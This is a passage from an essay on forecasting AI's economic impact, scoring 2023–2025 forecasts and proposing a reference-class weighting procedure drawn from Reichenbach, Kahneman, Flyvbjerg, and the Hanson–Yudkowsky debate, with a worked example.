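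This is the strongest evidence yet for treating AI as a general substitute for labour, since none of the four earlier technologies could take a client's brief and return finished work. But it is evidence only of what AI can do, and the surveys of jobs and hours mostly predate the newest models. The projects are also all ones that a freelancer can do remotely, so they exclude physical work and most jobs that depend on a long relationship with one employer.

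This question could soon become urgent. If the two scores lie on the logistic curve that Fisher and Pry used for substitution, with a ceiling of 100%, the index would pass 90% around September 2027. But a curve of this kind can always be fitted exactly to two points, and the hardest projects may take much longer than the rest.

### AI in research

AI has gone well beyond helping people with routine work in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it gets bigger (*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, New York Times, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), for which an Anthropic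 model found the core algorithm with no human input.

These results strongly support comparing AI with the microscope, which in Baily and colleagues' scheme is an invention that makes research more productive. So far they support the comparison mainly for mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check a proof within hours and nobody has to run a clinical trial or build a factory. Proofs also usually have small, slow economic effects.

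Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of AI's effect on AI research. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

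Both accounts could be true. Progress in a field often takes increasing effort to sustain, so AI might be a major factor because it supplies that extra effort, even if progress doesn't speed up. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The October account deserves more weight because it refers to a measured trend. It is evidence that the feedback behind forecasts of explosive growth had not visibly begun at Google by then, but it is weaker evidence about other laboratories.

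### Scoring the forecasts of 2023 to 2025

Some of the few forecasts that can already be checked came from businesses, which the Census Bureau asks whether they expect to use AI within six months. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. A forecast of no change would have been about as far off. Later answers were more accurate. Early in 2025, around 9% of businesses planned to use AI within six months, and actual use in June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026). Late that year, over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change from 18% would have been about three points too low.

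Other forecasts reach further ahead, so the data so far can only show whether they are on course. In May 2024 the economist Andrew Foerster, later a co-author of the San Francisco Fed's study of growth periods, thought it unlikely that the United States had entered a period of higher productivity growth. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that AI would make the leading company's progress in algorithms 50% faster by early 2026.

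| Forecast | Made | Latest figures | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: AI raises total factor productivity by 0.7% over ten years | 2024 | Time that workers say they save is worth about 1.6% | Probably too low |
| Foerster: a period of faster growth is unlikely | May 2024 | Output per hour up 2.5% a year since early 2023, total factor productivity up 0.7% | Undecided |
| Aghion and Bunel: gains within a few years, adding 0.8 points a year if AI matches computers | 2024 | Growth in output per hour up by 1 point, mostly from investment and heavier use of workers and machines | Size about right, cause unproven |
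| *AI 2027*: progress in algorithms 50% faster by early 2026 | April 2025 | Google reported no significant speed-up in October 2026 | Wrong for Google, unknown for the others |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: economic transformation takes decades | April 2025 | Use at work is shallow, and measured gains are small | On course, but far from due |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% by 2030 | May 2025 | 4.1% in July 2026 | No sign yet, and open until 2030 |

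The evidence against Acemoglu's forecast is stronger than the official productivity figures alone would suggest. After less than four years, workers' reports of time saved already imply more than twice the productivity gain he expected over a decade. People may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on something other than extra output. But for the forecast to hold, the actual gain would have to be less than half of what their reports imply, and AI would have to add nothing further until the 2030s.

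Aghion and Bunel's comparison of AI with computers will look good if output per hour keeps growing at 2.5% a year after investment slows. A return to 1.5% growth would suggest that spending on data centres had produced most of the boom.

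## How should disputes over the right comparison be settled?

Four years of data have ruled out few of the comparisons people make with AI, and its effect on growth may stay uncertain into the 2030s. In the meantime, someone who compares AI with electricity and someone who thinks it has no precedent will keep giving different probabilities for the same event. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Planners have found a practical method for dealing with it when they build railways and bridges, but people have argued for 20 years about whether that method works for AI.

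### One case, many classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the problem in 1949. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a man will die within ten years. He smokes, and 20% of smokers his age die within ten years. He also runs marathons, and only 5% of marathon runners his age do. Both figures can be right, and he belongs to both classes.

The two figures also don't determine the risk for people who smoke and run marathons. If a group of 1,000 smokers and a group of 1,000 runners have ten people in common, anywhere from none to all ten could die without changing either group's percentage.

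Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. But for a man who smokes and runs, neither smokers nor runners is the narrower class, and each added detail shrinks the class until he is its only member. Steam, electricity and computers all had uses across the economy, as AI does, but only AI writes essays and computer programs on request, so adding that one detail leaves no past cases from which to estimate its effect on growth.

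*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, not just those that define it as a frequency. Hájek's solution is that a probability always depends on a description. "The probability that AI raises growth" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that AI is a general-purpose technology". This explains how one event can have several probabilities, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle which description to act on.

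Insurers can live with this because they make thousands of predictions and can check them in many overlapping groups. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for people in that position but can't solve it for a single case, and there is only one AI boom to forecast.

### Why it works for railways and bridges

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Everyone guessed that it would take between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess of about two years. The team finished eight years later.

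Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called the team's first approach the inside view, in which people forecast from the details of their own plan. In the outside view, they ignore those details and look at what happened in a class of similar cases. Kahneman acknowledged in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's figures came from only an informal survey, but nobody on the team could have doubted which class to use.

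The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a method for governments. As Flyvbjerg (2006) explains in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the planner chooses a class of completed projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new project's estimate to match. The table shows the increases he calculated for the British transport department.

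| Class | Completed projects | Increase for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Increase for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The method suits these projects because there are dozens of cases, and the same outcome was recorded in the same units for each. Statistical tests also showed that the projects in each class carried similar risks. Cost estimates had also not become more accurate in 70 years, so old projects were a fair guide to new ones.

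Even here, someone has to choose the class. Flyvbjerg classed guided buses that run along tracks with rail and other guided buses with roads. For a scheme near the boundary with an estimated cost of £100 million, an 80% chance of staying within budget would require £157 million in the rail class and £132 million in the road class. Both classes imply that £100 million is too low, so the dispute is only over how much to add.

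The first practical use was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter expected it to cost about £320 million. Consultants using Flyvbjerg's figures estimated that a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and that £400 million had an 80% chance. The city later changed its plans, so nobody can score that forecast exactly. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, although the city had expected £545 million to pay for a longer one.

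Flyvbjerg accepts two limits of the method, both of which apply to AI. It can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the records, and a good reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology.

### The argument over AI

Hanson, the economist who divided economic history into periods of exponential growth, proposed using the outside view for technology in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a message to a futurist mailing list. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will happen instead of looking up how long similar ones took.

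Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at an institute concerned with advanced AI, disagreed in the same exchange. He argued that an outside view needs past cases almost as alike as repeated draws from one lottery, and that nothing in the past resembles the arrival of advanced AI that closely (Yudkowsky 2005). He called looser comparisons analogies and wrote that people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

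Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful even when the cases are not nearly identical. For example, a researcher could collect past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented and count how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson already had a good idea of how the count would turn out when he proposed it. There was also no ready-made list of such predictions, so the researcher's own expectations would influence which ones were included.

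Hanson later based his growth forecast on a class that included the start of farming and of industry. A commenter on the forum LessWrong instead put the expectation of an AI-driven transformation in the class of prophecies about a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and gave his own class, consisting of the origin of life and the arrival of human design. That class implies that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will be badly wrong. Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that AI resembled the cases in his class.

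Yudkowsky accepts the experiments behind the outside view. Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. But he points out that a student's next essay is as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other, whereas AI is not similar to farming in that way.

His test can mislead forecasters who apply it to steam, electricity, the internet and software. These four comparisons nearly pass, but only because steam differs from software at least as much as software differs from AI. A class of technologies with so little in common gives a very wide forecast. In Crafts's figures, for example, computers' peak contribution to growth was about seven times that of steam.

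In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson denied that he had tried to end the argument. He said the two views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is whether the concepts behind a forecast have a good record. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* he pointed out that economists had spent decades testing their theories of growth on other cases. In *Vet Abstractions*, on Overcoming Bias, he asked for similar testing in AI risk discussions generally. The challenge is fair, because Yudkowsky prefers to reason from causes to what he calls weak, vague predictions, which are hard to score.

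But Hanson's method also needs causal reasoning. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that he gives no rule for when his trend applies. Past economic transitions were all leaps forward, for example, but nobody would use them to judge whether a single bomb could kill everyone. We know they are irrelevant to that question only because we know something about bombs.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, proposed that people stop using the term and name the actual method instead. He listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his outside-view list and his inside-view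 list. He described an analogy as like a reference class but with fewer cases and weaker similarities.

One reviewer objected that people also misuse the word "truth," and thought it enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but preferred his own. Under either proposal, comparing AI with electricity is an analogy, and Flyvbjerg's success with 172 roads is little evidence that the analogy will forecast well.

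### What structure adds to an analogy

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether analogies can produce good forecasts when there are too few similar cases for statistics. They gave experts short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, each with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts simply predicted what would happen. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and said which possible outcome its own outcome matched. The researchers used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

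| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled only one | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Applying the fixed rule to the experts' analogies also gave better predictions than the experts' own judgment. In 22 cases, experts made a prediction that contradicted the analogies they had just listed. They were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Experts with more years in conflict management did no better, and neither did those who discussed the cases with others.

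The evidence is promising but limited. The study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and people who can recall several similar conflicts may know more or try harder. The gain was much smaller in the later test on special events. A few people decided how each conflict ended, and an expert may know a dozen precedents for such decisions.

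One result seems to contradict the finding that averaging older products beats picking one. When Green and Armstrong combined all of each expert's analogies, accuracy fell to about 40%. Sales curves may be easier to average than outcomes, because there is no meaningful midpoint between a strike and a settlement. Either way, relying on one rule for turning similarity into a forecast is risky.

### A procedure for people who disagree

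No experiment has tested a complete procedure for settling disputes about AI, but some evidence or argument supports each step of the following one.

People who argue about whether AI is "like electricity" should name one outcome, because some may be discussing adoption while others mean productivity or wages. Each side could, for example, estimate the probability that American output per hour will grow by at least 2.5% a year from 2027 to 2036, one percentage point above the 2005–2019 rate. If their estimates are similar, they don't disagree about productivity.

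**A written rule should decide which technologies belong in a class, and it should include failures.** Yudkowsky's main charge is that people choose a class to suit their conclusion, so the rule has to be written before anyone counts the outcomes. One possible rule is to include every technology that a government report described as likely to transform the economy within 20 years of its first sale. This would include nuclear power and nanotechnology as well as the computer. Someone with no stake in the answer should apply the rule. Green and Armstrong took a similar precaution when they asked experts to list analogies without considering how similar they were.

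Forecasters could test each reference class by using it to hindcast other technologies, starting from, say, the tenth year of each technology on the list. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose two of ten listed technologies raised productivity growth by a percentage point. A class that implied a probability of 0.4 for each would score 0.20, and a class that implied 0.2 would score 0.16. If the list left out the eight failures, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.64, and the worse forecast would look better.

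Both sides should combine several reference classes, weighting each by how well it did in hindcasts and how closely it resembles AI, and each side should write down its own weights. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised using several classes and comparing their statistics. If the statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. The record of averaging across products also favours using several classes.

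**One way to settle a dispute is to find the causal feature on which the classes differ.** This gives the rule that Hanson's critic found missing. For AI, the likely feature is whether it can do nearly all work, including research on better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view would not hold for AI of this kind, and AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) makes the same exception for AI that repeatedly improves itself.

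The feature can be hard to identify. Tawil's paper for the Carnegie Endowment traces the disagreement over jobs to two questions, when AI will do many tasks reliably and to what extent new jobs will appear. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* traces it instead to how capable AI will become and how fast it will spread. Someone who accepts the second account could overlook job creation, which was one of the main differences between the histories of steam and electricity.

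**Each side should register its predictions in advance.** A prediction helps only if the competing comparisons give it different probabilities. Fast adoption of chatbots can't show whether AI resembles software or will replace most labour, because both views imply it. A sharp rise in the pace of AI research would distinguish them, provided that both sides had agreed on how to measure it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* shows how hard it is to score predictions that weren't registered this way. It reviewed a debate that the two men held between 2008 and 2013, had to choose one document to work from, and could judge only the predictions for which strong evidence had since appeared.

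**Update.** When a registered prediction is resolved, each class's weight changes according to how probable that class had made the result:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the old weight of class $i$, and $L_i$ is the probability that this class gave to what happened.

### An example with invented numbers

Anna and Ben want to estimate the probability that AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point over the next decade. They also want to estimate the probability of an extreme outcome, which they define as output per hour growing by more than 10% a year. They agree on what each reference class implies but disagree about how much weight to give each one.

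| Class | Probability of a one-point rise | Probability of the extreme outcome | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Electricity | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Information technology | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| General substitute for labour | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Each forecast is the sum of the probabilities multiplied by the weights. For the one-point rise, Anna gets

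$$0.1(0.05) + 0.4(0.4) + 0.45(0.4) + 0.05(0.8) = 0.385$$

and Ben gets 0.445. He believes AI is four times as likely as Anna does to replace labour in general, but this hardly affects the answer. If they had argued only about electricity and information technology, it would not have affected the answer at all, because those two classes imply the same probability.

Anna's probability for the extreme outcome is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, and Ben's is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A $10 million precaution that would prevent a $300 million loss is worth buying if the probability is above 3.3%, so Ben should buy it and Anna shouldn't.

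Suppose they register a prediction about the pace of AI research and agree that its probability is 0.5 if AI is a general substitute for labour, 0.1 if it belongs in the electricity or information technology class, and 0.05 if it belongs in the steam class. The table shows how their forecasts of the extreme outcome change if the prediction fails, if it comes true, and if a second, independent prediction with the same probabilities also comes true.

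| | Anna's weight on general substitute | Anna's extreme forecast | Ben's weight on general substitute | Ben's extreme forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 1.5% | 20% | 6% |
| Prediction fails | 3% | 0.8% | 12% | 3.6% |
| Prediction comes true | 22% | 6.5% | 57% | 17% |
| Second one comes true too | 59% | 18% | 87% | 26% |

After one success, Anna should buy the precaution as well. After two successes, Ben's forecast is about one and a half times hers instead of four times. They could also find out now whether they mainly disagree about the weights or about the 0.3, which neither of them got from history.

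### Four objections

The first difficulty is that a handful of cases can't support precise probabilities. If three of six candidate technologies raised growth substantially, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 12% to 88%. A written rule might turn up 20 or 30 candidates, which would help, but most would have poor records. The class probabilities should therefore be ranges, and a forecast that changes greatly within those ranges isn't much use. In the example, Anna and Ben would still roughly agree on the one-point rise even if the 0.4 probabilities were fairly far off, because they put similar weights on the classes concerned.

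The cases also depend on each other. Computers run on electricity, most of the world's electricity comes from turbines driven by steam, and the internet is made of computers and software. If the outcomes of four cases have an average correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.5} = 1.6$$

independent cases. Dependence also makes it easy to tilt the result by accident. With equal weights on all four classes, the extreme outcome in the example has a probability of 7.5%. If someone lists computers, the internet and software separately instead of as information technology, there are six classes and the probability drops to 5%, although nobody has learned anything. Closely related technologies should share a single weight.

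Critics could also say that the conclusion is built into the weights, and for the extreme outcome this is largely true. Anna's 1.5% and Ben's 6% follow almost entirely from the weight each puts on the general-substitute class. Hindcasts can help test the weights on steam and electricity, but not the weight on this class, because no past technology has replaced labour in general. Writing the weights down lets other people see the assumption and challenge it. Anyone who thinks the extreme outcome has a 10% chance must put a weight of at least a third on the general-substitute class or argue that 0.3 is too low a probability for that outcome within the class.

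Finally, AI may be unlike every earlier technology in ways that nobody has listed. People have often been wrong when they said this about new inventions, as Hanson pointed out about the dot-com boom, but it could still be true of AI. A forecaster can allow for it by reserving some weight for "none of these." If Anna reserves 10% and scales down her other weights, her probability of a one-point rise can be between 35% and 45%, and her probability of the extreme outcome between 1.4% and 11.4%, depending on what the unknown class would imply. The unlisted possibility matters far more for the extreme outcome. Past technologies can't narrow that range, but evidence about what AI systems can do might.
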